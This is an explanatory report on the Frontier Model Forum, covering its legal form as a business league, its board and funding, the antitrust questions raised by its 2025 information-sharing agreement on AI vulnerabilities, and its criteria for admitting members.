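# The Frontier Model Forum: legal form, membership rules and the 2025 information-sharing agreement

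## What the Forum is and why its members need rules for talking to each other

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit organisation through which six competing AI developers work together on the safety and security of their most capable models. By the dates in the Forum's *Publications* list, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still the only members in June 2026. Its member firms fund it through fees and send representatives to its board. It falls under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations, which are exempt from income tax. The Forum is small for a body with such members. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $3 million for fiscal 2025, up from $2 million the year before.

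The founders set out their plans in a joint announcement, which appeared on one of their sites as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. They named four objectives: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and outside experts, and help for applications that address problems such as climate change and early cancer detection. The list is shorter now. On its website the Frontier Model Forum gives three mandates:

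1. to identify best practices and support the development of standards for frontier AI safety and security;
2. to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security;
3. to facilitate information sharing on the subject among government, academia, civil society and industry.

The Forum's stated aims no longer mention climate or cancer, and every line now mentions security alongside safety. The Forum describes its main concern as significant risks to public safety and security, including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyber threats. "Frontier" means roughly the state of the art. For membership purposes, the Forum's working definition of a frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models widely deployed for at least 12 months.

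Of the Forum's mandates, information sharing is the one that needs legal work. Jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, show why sharing is useful. A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can repair its own model, but a rival whose model has the same weakness may hear of it only after someone has used it. In March 2025 the Forum reported that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The agreement took about a year of work with the firms' experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

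### What Section 1 forbids

The lawyers were there because the members are competitors, and sharing information between competitors can raise problems under American competition ("antitrust") law. The main provision is Section 1 of the federal Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade.

Section 1 covers only joint action, so it doesn't apply to a developer that decides by itself to delay a model or match a rival's published price. But an agreement need not be written or explicit. Courts can infer one from what firms told each other and what they did next, even if they communicated through a go-between. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, gives the example of a sales manager who tells an industry consultant that his company plans to raise prices. If the consultant passes this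 on and competitors change their own pricing, the message could help show an agreement, provided that other evidence points the same way. The Forum's staff are go-betweens too, so sharing a release plan with another member through them is no safer than sharing it directly.

Once there is an agreement, courts judge it by one of two tests. Under the per se rule, some kinds of agreement are illegal even if the defendant can show that they did some good. Price fixing is the classic example. According to the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, the Justice Department's position is that competitors may not pool their independent decisions in order to raise, fix, peg or stabilise prices. In 2014 guidance, the FTC grouped agreements to limit output with price fixing and warned that both could lead to criminal charges.

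Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefit to competition. Public safety does not count as a separate benefit, so a developer defending cooperation on safety would have to show that it helped competition, for example by making products better or giving customers something they could not otherwise have had.

Firms that violate antitrust law can be sued by the government and by private parties they have harmed, who can seek triple damages, according to an FTC guide to the antitrust laws. Most states also have their own antitrust statutes. Meeting inside a trade association doesn't shield the firms. The FTC regards most association work as harmless or good for competition, including setting standards that protect the public. But it warns that competitors who break the law through an association are still liable, and it lists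 safety codes among the possible disguises for price fixing.

### Why facts alone can be a problem

Rivals that agree to exchange information are subject to Section 1 even if they promise each other nothing else, because the arrangement to exchange information is itself an agreement. In a paper on the subject, the U.S. Department of Justice noted that exchanges likely to affect prices may in some circumstances be illegal in themselves. It cited a case in which the Supreme Court found an exchange of price information but no agreement to stick to a price schedule. Section 1 therefore applies to the Forum's March 2025 agreement, but it is still an open question whether the agreement restrains trade unreasonably.

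Sharing information can harm competition by reducing rivals' uncertainty about each other's plans. A firm that does not know what its rival will charge next quarter has a reason to keep its own price low. Once it learns that the rival plans to hold its price steady, that reason weakens, and the same is true for the rival. Prices can then stay high even though neither firm has committed to anything. The FTC's 2014 guidance describes a case in which the chief executives of two hair-transplant companies told each other about future products, price floors, discounts and expansion plans. The agency charged that this violated the FTC Act, concluding that the exchange could make coordination easier by reducing each company's uncertainty about the other and that it served no legitimate business purpose.

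Lawyers use the term "competitively sensitive information" for non-public facts, such as prices, costs, customers, output plans and release dates, that could help rivals align their conduct. The FTC's guidance treats information about prices, costs, output, customers and strategic plans as riskier to share than technical information, current and future plans as riskier than old data, and figures that identify a company as riskier than pooled ones. In a speech on information exchange, an FTC commissioner used "price information" to include costs, inventories and capacities. The National Law Review lists future marketing plans and new product offerings among the topics that association members should almost always avoid.

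None of this guidance was written for AI developers, so applying it to them takes some judgment. The table gives the closest match in the guidance for five kinds of information that AI developers normally keep to themselves.

| Fact about one developer | Nearest category in the guidance | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned prices for access to a model | Price | Hold its own price instead of cutting it |
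| Names of large customers and their terms | Customers | Leave those customers alone, or bid only just enough |
| Release date of the next model | Future plans, new products | Delay its own release without fear of losing ground |
| Computing power set aside for the next training run | Cost and capacity | Judge how hard it has to invest |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | New products, strategic plans | Decide whether its own next model needs to be better |

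### A harmless exchange and a dangerous one

Before the agreement existed, the Forum tested sharing on a small scale. Anthropic had published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had published reports on malicious use of its models. The Forum briefed members on the main lessons and helped notify researchers at the other firms. It is hard to see how this harmed competition. The information was already public and mostly technical, and it included nothing about prices, customers or plans. A firm that repairs its model after such a notice becomes a stronger competitor. FTC staff took a similar view when money-transfer companies proposed a shared database of agents that any of them had dropped for breaking the law or company policy. The staff saw little risk of price coordination and some gain in compliance, and did not intend to challenge the proposal.

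Now suppose that three developers at the same kind of meeting each mention the month in which they plan to release their next model. Nobody asks for a promise. One had planned to hurry to avoid coming second, but now learns that it has six months to spare. It takes the extra time, the others notice, and customers wait longer for better models while paying the old price. A lawyer for those customers could point out that direct rivals had shared future plans, identified by company, when no safety purpose required it.

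If the three went further and agreed to hold their models back, they would be making coordinated commitments. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how a court could characterise such commitments as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed in public to slow their development. Three of the four defendants belong to the Forum. The allegation concerns public statements about pace, though, and is so far unproven.

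Most real cases will fall between these two. Suppose a developer finds, while testing an unreleased model, that it can break into well-defended networks unaided. Other developers would want to know, because their own next models may be close behind, but the warning would also show them how good a competitor's next product is. This kind of fact is the hardest for the Forum to handle, and "capabilities of concern" is one of the three things the agreement covers. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, an analysis on the legal-news site Mondaq, finds that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity is a useful model for sharing technical threats and vulnerabilities but does not necessarily settle questions about coordination on capabilities, development pace or release timing.

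People who agree on all of this still disagree about how much antitrust law hinders cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating even where the benefit is demonstrable. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, asked a House subcommittee for clear guidance on what security information firms may share (see his written testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). Enforcers have been less sympathetic. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that the existing framework could accommodate safety coordination and offered to meet any developer with a concern, and that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, held that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the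 law does not prohibit it. The question was still open in November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to a panel of contributors.

Kanter is probably right about the jailbreak notice. His answer is less useful to an engineer who must decide this afternoon whether they may share a test result on an unreleased model with a rival. A rule written in advance would help that engineer a good deal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes the related point that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses value when participants fear legal liability or the loss of a competitive edge.

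### Four decisions and the documents behind them

The Forum's rules involve four decisions. The first is its legal form, which determines who controls it and whom it may serve. The second is whom to admit, because a club of leading firms can harm those it keeps out. The third is the agenda, which determines which subjects rivals discuss. The fourth concerns the information-sharing agreement, which has to specify what members may share and what recipients may do with that information.

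Outsiders can partly follow each decision. The Forum describes its governance and funding online, and its *Membership* page gives the admission criteria. As of September 2026, its publications list included 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, along with comments to US government bodies and Meserole's testimony. The newest addition, from November 2026, is *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and is open for public comment until 21 December.

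The Forum itself wrote the four main texts on the agreement: the announcement of March 2025, a standing page called *FMF Information Sharing*, the *Progress Update* of February 2026, and the issue brief of May 2026. The brief is the most informative because it lists the covered uses, meaning the purposes for which a recipient may use the information it receives.

The text of the agreement is not public. As of March 2026, the menu and publications list on the Frontier Model Forum's website did not include bylaws, an antitrust policy or the charter that the founders promised in 2023. In its February 2026 update, the Forum reported that its "legal and technical infrastructure" had supported confidential exchange while "ensuring antitrust compliance". Readers can compare the published categories and uses with the law, but must rely on the Forum's word for how the clauses are written and whether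 members follow them. None of the four texts mentions whether a lawyer reviews a message before it goes to the other five firms.

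## Choosing the legal form: a trade association that does not lobby

The founders incorporated the Forum in Delaware in 2023 and set it up as a business league rather than a charity. That choice affects who may control the organisation, whom it must benefit and which funders get a tax deduction, but it does not protect the members from liability under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

### What the tax code asks of a business league

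The IRS's *Exemption requirements* defines a business league as an association of persons that exists to promote their common business interest and does not run an ordinary business for profit. The league's work must improve conditions in one or more lines of business. No private individual may take a share of its net earnings, and it must receive meaningful support from its members.

The Supreme Court has read the "line of business" condition strictly. In *National Muffler Dealers Association v. United States* (1979), it upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt a group of Midas muffler dealers because the group served one brand rather than an industry. The Forum probably meets the condition, since its members are rivals with separate products and outside developers can read its issue briefs and technical reports for free. The private exchange of threat information fits the condition less well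 because it looks more like a service to particular members. The IRS warns in its audit guide that a league can lose its exemption if such services become its primary activity. The risk looks small because information sharing is one of several things the Forum does, but it would grow if the Forum published less and became mainly an alert service for six companies.

A charity under section 501(c)(3) would have been more attractive to outside donors, who can deduct their gifts to a charity. They get no charitable deduction for contributions to a 501(c)(6) body such as the Forum, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *New IRS Technical Guide Creates a Resource for 501(c)(6) Trade Associations*. A private foundation also has to supervise a grant to the Forum more closely than a grant to a public charity. Member firms lose little, because a company can generally deduct association dues as a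 business expense, according to the accounting firm Dean Dorton.

In exchange, the firms get control. A business league may openly serve its members' common interest, and the members may appoint everyone who oversees it. A charity must serve the public rather than its members' private interests, and one that depended on large donations from six companies would also struggle to show the broad public support that separates a public charity from a private foundation.

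### Lobbying: allowed by law, renounced by policy

Federal tax law lets a business league lobby without limit, even if lobbying is all it does. The main condition is that it either tells its members what share of their dues went to lobbying, which they then can't deduct, or pays a tax itself. The Forum says on its website that it does not lobby at all.

Its first tax return, for July 2023 to June 2024, is consistent with that. Siviq republishes the IRS data on its page *Form 990, Part VI, Section A, Line 6*. The Forum ticked the box for organisations whose lobbying spending, if any, was all in-house and at most $2,000. The IRS excuses such organisations from the notice rules. But this is only one return, from a period when the Forum had just begun to hire, and Siviq has none for a later year.

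The policy against lobbying allows the Forum to take part in policy debates. The Forum answered a White House request for comments on a national AI plan in its *FMF Response* (2025), and Meserole has testified before a House subcommittee. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't count testimony to a committee or replies to a published call for comments as lobbying contacts, so the Forum can do both and still accurately say that it does not lobby.

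Lobbying is an odd thing to give up under competition law, because it is among the safest things rivals can do together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not prohibit railroads from campaigning jointly for laws against truckers. The protection covers little beyond appeals to government. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, had packed the annual meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. They argued that influencing the code amounted to petitioning state and local governments, because those governments routinely adopt it. The Court refused to grant them immunity.

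By that reasoning, the Forum's reply to the White House is protected, but a Forum document on best practice is not, even if a regulator later copies it into a rule. The Forum has therefore given up lobbying, which is low-risk, and kept some activities that need more care. It may have done so because six rivals would have trouble agreeing on a position on a bill that affects each of them differently, and because officials may trust technical advice more from a body that isn't also asking for votes.

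### Why the form gives no shelter from antitrust law

Section 1 covers only joint action, so it would not apply to the Forum's decisions if courts treated the Forum as a single company. *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010) makes it very hard to persuade a court to do so. The league's teams licensed their logos through a jointly owned corporation, which in 2000 gave Reebok an exclusive licence to make team headwear. American Needle, a hat maker that lost its licence as a result, sued. The league argued that it and its teams acted as one entity when they licensed the logos.

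A unanimous Supreme Court asked whether the arrangement, whatever its corporate form, brought together parties that would otherwise make their own decisions. The teams were separate businesses that competed with one another, including in the market for their logos, so the licensing decisions were joint acts of the teams. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to judge under the rule of reason whether the licence was illegal.

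The parallel with the Forum isn't exact, since the teams sold their own property through the joint corporation and the Forum sells nothing for its members. But its board members work for competing companies, which appoint them. If the board voted to recommend a minimum waiting period before each release, a court could easily treat the vote as a joint decision by six developers.

Non-profit status also doesn't exempt an association from the FTC's authority if the association provides substantial economic benefit to its for-profit members, as the Supreme Court held in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The dentists' association was itself tax-exempt under 501(c)(6). A business league is more exposed to that authority than a charity because its purpose is to serve its members' business interests.

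The association can also be liable in its own right. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a society that published safety codes for boilers. An officer of one manufacturer sat on the relevant committee and helped arrange an official letter interpreting the code. His company's salesmen then used the letter to tell customers that a competitor's device was unsafe. The Court held the society liable even though it had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The Forum also relies on working groups staffed partly by its members' employees. An employee who misused a Forum document against a smaller developer could expose the Forum, which had net assets of $974,676 in June 2024, to triple damages.

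A federal appeals court held in *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015) that taking part in trade-association meetings, including ones where firms exchange information and argue for strategies, does not in itself suggest an illegal agreement. A company can belong to an association without being party to everything its fellow members do. This distinction helps members of large associations more than members of the Forum, where every firm has a seat on the board and would find it hard to claim it did not know about a board decision.

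Joint ventures can also reduce their antitrust exposure under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. If they qualify and notify the government, they can limit plaintiffs to actual damages instead of triple damages. MLCommons, a consortium known for its AI benchmarks, filed a notification in January 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026). There is no known notification from the Forum.

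According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, three of the members want to create a separate standards organisation for AI safety without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A new corporation would not change the analysis, because its decisions would still be those of three competitors.

### Who sits on the board

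Meserole runs the Forum under the oversight of its board. According to the tax return, there is one class of voting members, and each of them appoints one director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* of December 2025 lists these six:

| Member firm | Director | Job title |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
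| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Four of the six titles are in policy or public affairs, Crampton's is in responsible AI, and only Foster's does not name a policy or safety function. This is fairly reassuring for competition law because none of the six appears to set prices or negotiate with large customers. They therefore have less information about prices and customers to disclose accidentally, and less power to act on what they hear.

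A board of policy staff makes a conversation about prices unlikely, but it does much less to prevent one about release plans or slowing down. Someone who runs national security policy at a developer may well brief officials on a powerful model before its release, and a chief responsible AI officer is likely to know which products are close to launch. These are also the people with whom a rival would most naturally raise the idea of slowing down.

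The list also does not show who receives technical warnings. The engineers and security staff who can use a report about a jailbreak work with the Forum below board level. For example, the Forum's biology programme held a meeting every two months for experts from inside and outside the member firms. The annual report does not give the names and jobs of the people in these groups, which a reader would need to understand how information moves between the companies.

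The Frontier Model Forum's tax return and its public description of its board don't quite match. The return reports five voting directors in the Forum's first year. Four came from the founding firms, and the fifth was apparently Meserole, who is listed as a director as well as executive director and secretary. The Forum's website describes a board of member representatives, and Meserole is not among the six directors in the annual report. The Forum may have changed its rules, or the directors may be counted differently in the two documents. The bylaws would settle the matter. Asked on the return how the public can see its governing documents, the Forum answered that it had spent the year developing them, had added information about eligibility and governance to its website, and planned to do more.

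By then the Forum had some of the paperwork that would matter in an antitrust case. It reported that it kept minutes of board and committee meetings and had a conflict-of-interest policy, under which every director signs an annual statement and some must disclose financial interests and family relations. Those disclosures help guard against self-dealing, but they don't address the conflict that arises because the firms' directors work for competing companies. The Forum also reported that it had no written policy on keeping documents or protecting whistleblowers, though it may have adopted both since.

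### The advisory board that dropped out of sight

The Frontier Model Forum's founders planned for some outside influence. In *Our purpose*, part of the July 2023 launch announcement, they said they would set up an Advisory Board "over the coming months", with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide strategy and priorities. In September 2024, the Forum still wrote on its website that a global advisory board, including leaders from academia and civil society, would inform its work. By September 2026 that sentence was no longer there. The annual report names no advisers, and there is no public sign that the Forum ever appointed any.

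An advisory board would have had no vote, so its absence does not change who formally controls the Forum. But without one, the Forum lacks a group of people with no stake in any of the six companies who could have seen the agenda and objected to it. They could also have warned the members when a safety project was drifting towards their commercial plans. That job now falls to the Forum's staff and lawyers, whom the members pay.

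### Fees, spending and the AI Safety Fund

In its first year the Forum collected $2,000,000 in dues and spent $1,026,420. Legal fees were $202,278, about a fifth of the spending and two and a half times the wages of all staff other than the executive director. The return does not itemize the legal work. It may include the founding documents that any new corporation needs and early work on the information-sharing agreement, which probably began that year.

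The four founders paid $2 million in total that year, and six members paid $3 million the next. These totals would fit an equal fee of $500,000 per firm, in which case Anthropic pays as much as Google, but the return does not list dues by firm.

The annual report also charts the Forum's spending by category. Taking the two years in the order the report prints them, the share spent on programmes rose from 55% to 61%, administration fell from 42% to 35% and development rose from 3% to 4%. The tax return doesn't show the split for the first year, because business leagues need not divide their costs by function and the Forum did not. If the 55% applies to the total on the return, programmes cost about $565,000 that year.

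These figures do not include the largest sum connected with the Forum, the $12 million AI Safety Fund for outside research. The four founding firms set up the fund in late 2023 with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute managed it at first, and the Forum's return for that period shows no grants paid. A first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over the fund. In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to a further 11 recipients.

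Some of the grants have funded tools that developers and regulators can use. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot virus lab work. Nemesys Insights, another grantee, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models assist with bacterial weapons, and is delaying publication until a hazard review is complete.

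The change of manager matters because one of the fund's aims is to enable independent evaluations of frontier models. An outside institute used to separate the companies from the researchers who test their products. Now the companies' own association runs the fund, under a board that the companies appoint. A researcher whose test reflects badly on one member would have to apply to that association for the next grant. The annual report does not explain how the Forum selects recipients or whether directors see the proposals. Publishing those rules would be an easy way to address this concern, though most of the money has already been allocated. Meserole's letter in the same report puts the total allocated at more than $10 million, which leaves less than $2 million for the narrowly scoped projects that the Forum plans to fund next.

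## Setting the admission test: frontier capability and a safety record

A company that joins the Forum gets a seat on the board and access to the private channel for threat information, which can include early warning of a dangerous jailbreak. If the admission test is too loose, sensitive material may reach firms that can't protect it, but if it is too strict, six leading developers may end up keeping a useful service from their rivals, which competition law can treat as a restraint of trade.

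The Frontier Model Forum's membership has grown only once, when Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, almost ten months after the launch, bringing the total to six firms. Meserole named the same six in his House testimony of 4 June 2026, and the dated announcements on the Forum's website included no new member as of September. In November 2026 the Forum released its jailbreak rating framework with supporting statements from every member except Meta. Companies skip press statements for many reasons, and there is no public sign that Meta has left.

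### How the criteria changed

The launch announcement that Google published in July 2023 gives the founders' criteria. By June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed a longer set on its membership page.

| Subject | July 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Develop and deploy frontier models | Provide evidence of the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale |
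| Safety | Demonstrate strong commitment, through technical and institutional approaches | Publicly acknowledge public-safety and societal risks; publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them; provide evidence of safety reviews throughout a model's life that may delay or suspend deployment; provide evidence of support for safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of societal impact |
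| Contribution | Be willing to join in shared initiatives and support the Forum | Commit to taking part in workshops and activities, and to funding the Forum's safety efforts for at least three years |

The founders' wording required a member to both develop and deploy frontier models. Microsoft was an awkward fit because its leading AI products in 2023 ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had developed. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum explained that every member had to show it was "actively building toward or deploying" such models. The word "or" made the test much easier to meet, which suited both newcomers. Amazon sold access to Anthropic's Claude through its cloud service but had no comparable model of its own, and Meta was still training the largest version of Llama 3.

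The later wording is looser still. A firm has to prove only that it has the expertise and resources, so it does not need a frontier model on the market when it applies. It might not need to develop models at all. A phone maker that built another company's frontier model into millions of handsets would arguably "deploy at scale", although no such firm has joined. The membership page is slightly inconsistent, since its introduction describes firms able to "develop and deploy" but the criterion below uses "or". The Frontier Model Forum's December 2025 annual report also uses "or", so the Forum probably applies that rule.

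The Forum rewrote its safety clause to list things an applicant can show rather than an attitude it should have. Outsiders can check some of them, because the applicant must acknowledge the risks and publish its guidelines. The evidence about internal reviews and research support apparently goes only to the Forum. The Forum seems to have either added the publishing requirement late or applied it leniently at first, because Amazon and Meta published their frameworks for managing severe risks from frontier models in February 2025, about nine months after they joined. Both had published more general material on responsible AI before that.

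The contribution clause now requires a three-year financial commitment, whereas in 2023 the founders asked for support without mentioning money or a term. If the members still pay equal fees of about $500,000 a year, as the Forum's revenue suggests, a new member would be promising about $1.5 million, which is very little for a company that can train a frontier model. The term probably matters more than the sum, because it stops a firm from joining for a single briefing and then leaving. If the term already applied when Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, they are committed until May 2027.

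### Defining "frontier"

The admission test depends on what counts as a frontier model. The founders defined frontier models as large, versatile machine-learning systems that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this covers only models still in development, because a released model is an existing one and can't exceed itself. But the founders also required members to deploy frontier models, so under the literal definition none of the four founders qualified. They presumably meant something like "at or near the best", and nobody held them to the exact wording.

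By September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* used the 12-month definition instead of this one. The newer definition compares a model with those that have been widely deployed for at least a year, so a developer no longer has to outperform its strongest rival's newest model. The Forum says it made the definition broader than the current state of the art to bring in more organisations that could contribute.

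Two details of the wording widen the test a little further. A model can qualify through "conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments", so a general-purpose model with middling benchmark scores might still qualify if it was unusually good at, say, finding software flaws. A model also has to outperform all *other* models that have been out for a year, so the best year-old model still counts as a frontier model until a better one has been out for a year.

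Lawmakers instead set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, in EU law and 10²⁶ in California and New York. A developer can count these operations before releasing a model, and the threshold stays fixed until lawmakers amend it. A model above the threshold stays above it as the field advances, whereas the same model would drop out of the Forum's class once enough better models were a year old.

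A badly drawn definition also has different consequences for lawmakers and the Forum. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that if lawmakers define the category too broadly, fairly harmless models will face unnecessary regulation. For the Forum, a broad definition sends sensitive warnings to more recipients, while a narrow one excludes developers whose models may share the weakness a warning describes.

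### The test on 4 December 2026

Suppose a company applied on 4 December 2026. The Forum names no single index for comparing models, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, is a reasonable stand-in because it combines many benchmarks into one score.

Only models released on or before 4 December 2025 would count towards the bar. Of these, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, has the highest score in Epoch's table, at 153.4. A company that could develop or deploy a better general-purpose model at scale would meet the capability criterion.

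The bar would have been lower three weeks earlier, because Gemini 3 Pro had not yet been out for a year. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, so the bar rose by at most 3.4 points on 18 November 2026. Each new leader will raise it again a year after release. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. If the Forum used that index, Fable 5.2 would be a candidate to set the bar in late 2027.

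The 12-month rule amounts to a requirement to be less than a year behind the leader, so companies can be judged roughly even without a score for each of their models. Epoch has estimated that Chinese developers trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average from 2023. A company with that lag would meet the requirement with some margin. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, are therefore likely to pass, although an average for a whole country is weak evidence about either firm. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) claimed that its Grok 4.6 matched models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in mid-2026, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6, claiming GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5-level intelligence* (2026). Even if that claim is somewhat exaggerated, Grok 4.6 would be ahead of a model from November 2025.

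| Company | Member? | Evidence | Meets the capability criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | GPT-6 Astra scores 167 on Epoch's index | Yes, by 13.6 points |
| Google | Yes | Gemini 3 Pro sets the bar, and Gemini 4 Carbon is newer and stronger | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Both sell other developers' frontier models through their cloud services | Yes, as deployers |
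| Meta | Yes | Develops its own Muse models | Probably, on expertise and resources |
| SpaceXAI | No | Its own claims for Grok 4.6 | Very probably |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | Average lag of Chinese developers | Probably |
| Mistral | No | Its models have usually trailed the leaders by more than the Chinese ones have | Doubtful |

Close cases would depend on choices the Forum has not explained. A different index could reverse the result for a firm like Mistral. It is also unclear whether "widely deployed" covers a model that its maker first offered as a preview or withdrew before the year was up. Since the criterion concerns a firm's expertise and resources, Meta doesn't fail it by releasing a cheap model for repetitive tasks, as it did in November 2026 with Muse Ember.

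Even with these uncertainties, capability can't explain why the Forum has only six members. At least one non-member very probably meets the capability test, and a company such as SpaceXAI has a stronger claim to meeting it than Amazon had in May 2024. Either the non-members have not applied, or they fall short on safety, or the members don't want them. The Forum does not publish applications, so people outside it can't tell which.

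The safety criterion doesn't obviously rule out all of them. In its August 2025 risk management framework, xAI set out how it would test for dangerous capabilities. SpaceX has since signed the White House accord on AI safety controls, as have four of the Forum's members. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each signatory is to set up its own safety-monitoring team and appoint an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. These promises are not yet a track record, but the Forum faced a similar choice when it admitted Amazon and Meta before they had published their frontier frameworks.

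Reflection AI, an American company that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, looks fairly strong on safety too. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026), its safety framework allows for withholding a model when severe risks could not be reversed after release, and it used outside evaluators to test its model Beam. It is less clear whether Beam meets the capability criterion.

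DeepSeek would find it harder to gain admission. The criteria don't exclude Chinese firms, but Meserole testified that DeepSeek has been accused of adversarial distillation, allegedly training on American models' outputs at scale and against their terms of service. The companies that believe they are the victims are among the members that would presumably have a say in its application.

### When an association may keep a rival out

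The Forum's restricted membership drew criticism at once. Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* called the Forum mostly symbolic and pointed out that Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were missing. The omission of xAI was easy to defend in July 2023, because the company was two weeks old and had no model. Meta, however, had just released Llama 2, and it joined ten months later.

A more general version of the complaint is that leading firms can write safety requirements that only they can afford to meet. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, that warns of capture and "regulatory moats". The paper is about auditing AI companies, but the worry also applies to the Forum because the incumbents have set the criteria and appoint the board.

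American law gives an excluded rival some grounds for a challenge, but they are limited. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court considered the bylaws of a news cooperative with more than 1,200 member newspapers. The bylaws barred members from passing news to outsiders and made admission much harder for a newspaper that would compete with an existing member. The board alone could admit a newspaper that competed with no member. A competing applicant needed a majority vote of the whole membership and had to make a large payment, unless the member it would compete with waived its objection. The Court held that the bylaws violated the Sherman Act, even though other news agencies existed and a newspaper could publish without the Associated Press. The cooperative could still choose its members, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant competed with them.

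Forty years later the Court made it harder to condemn an exclusion automatically. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, which lowered its members' supply costs by sharing its profits with them. It expelled Pacific Stationery with no explanation, notice or hearing. The Court would not apply the per se rule unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something rivals needed to compete. Otherwise courts should use the rule of reason, even if the expelled member had no fair hearing.

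The Forum's rules compare fairly well with those in *Associated Press*. No published criterion makes competition with a member a reason to refuse an applicant, and every applicant would compete with all or most of the members. An excluded developer could still try to show that the members applied the criteria more strictly to a rival they feared. It would want minutes and emails to compare its treatment with that of Amazon and Meta, and it could use the gap between "building toward" a frontier model in 2024 and having one in 2026.

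Under *Northwest*, a court would ask what the Forum controls. Its members include the makers of several of the strongest models, which makes a claim of market power plausible. But the Forum's briefs and reports are free, and SpaceXAI and DeepSeek have built competitive models without belonging. An outsider mainly misses the private channel, and the Forum says it wants its sharing to support the wider field over time. A developer that hears of a jailbreak some weeks late has a real problem but would struggle to show that it can't compete. Its lawyers would therefore probably have to argue under the rule of reason and prove that the exclusion hurt customers as well as their client.

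The Forum could answer that a small membership keeps dangerous details from spreading. This is a fairly good reason for the safety criterion but a weaker one for the capability criterion, because being behind on benchmarks doesn't make a firm careless with secrets, and a jailbreak that works on a leading model often works on weaker ones too. A better defence of the capability criterion is that the agreement covers threats specific to the most advanced models, so firms well behind the frontier have little to report and less need of the warnings.

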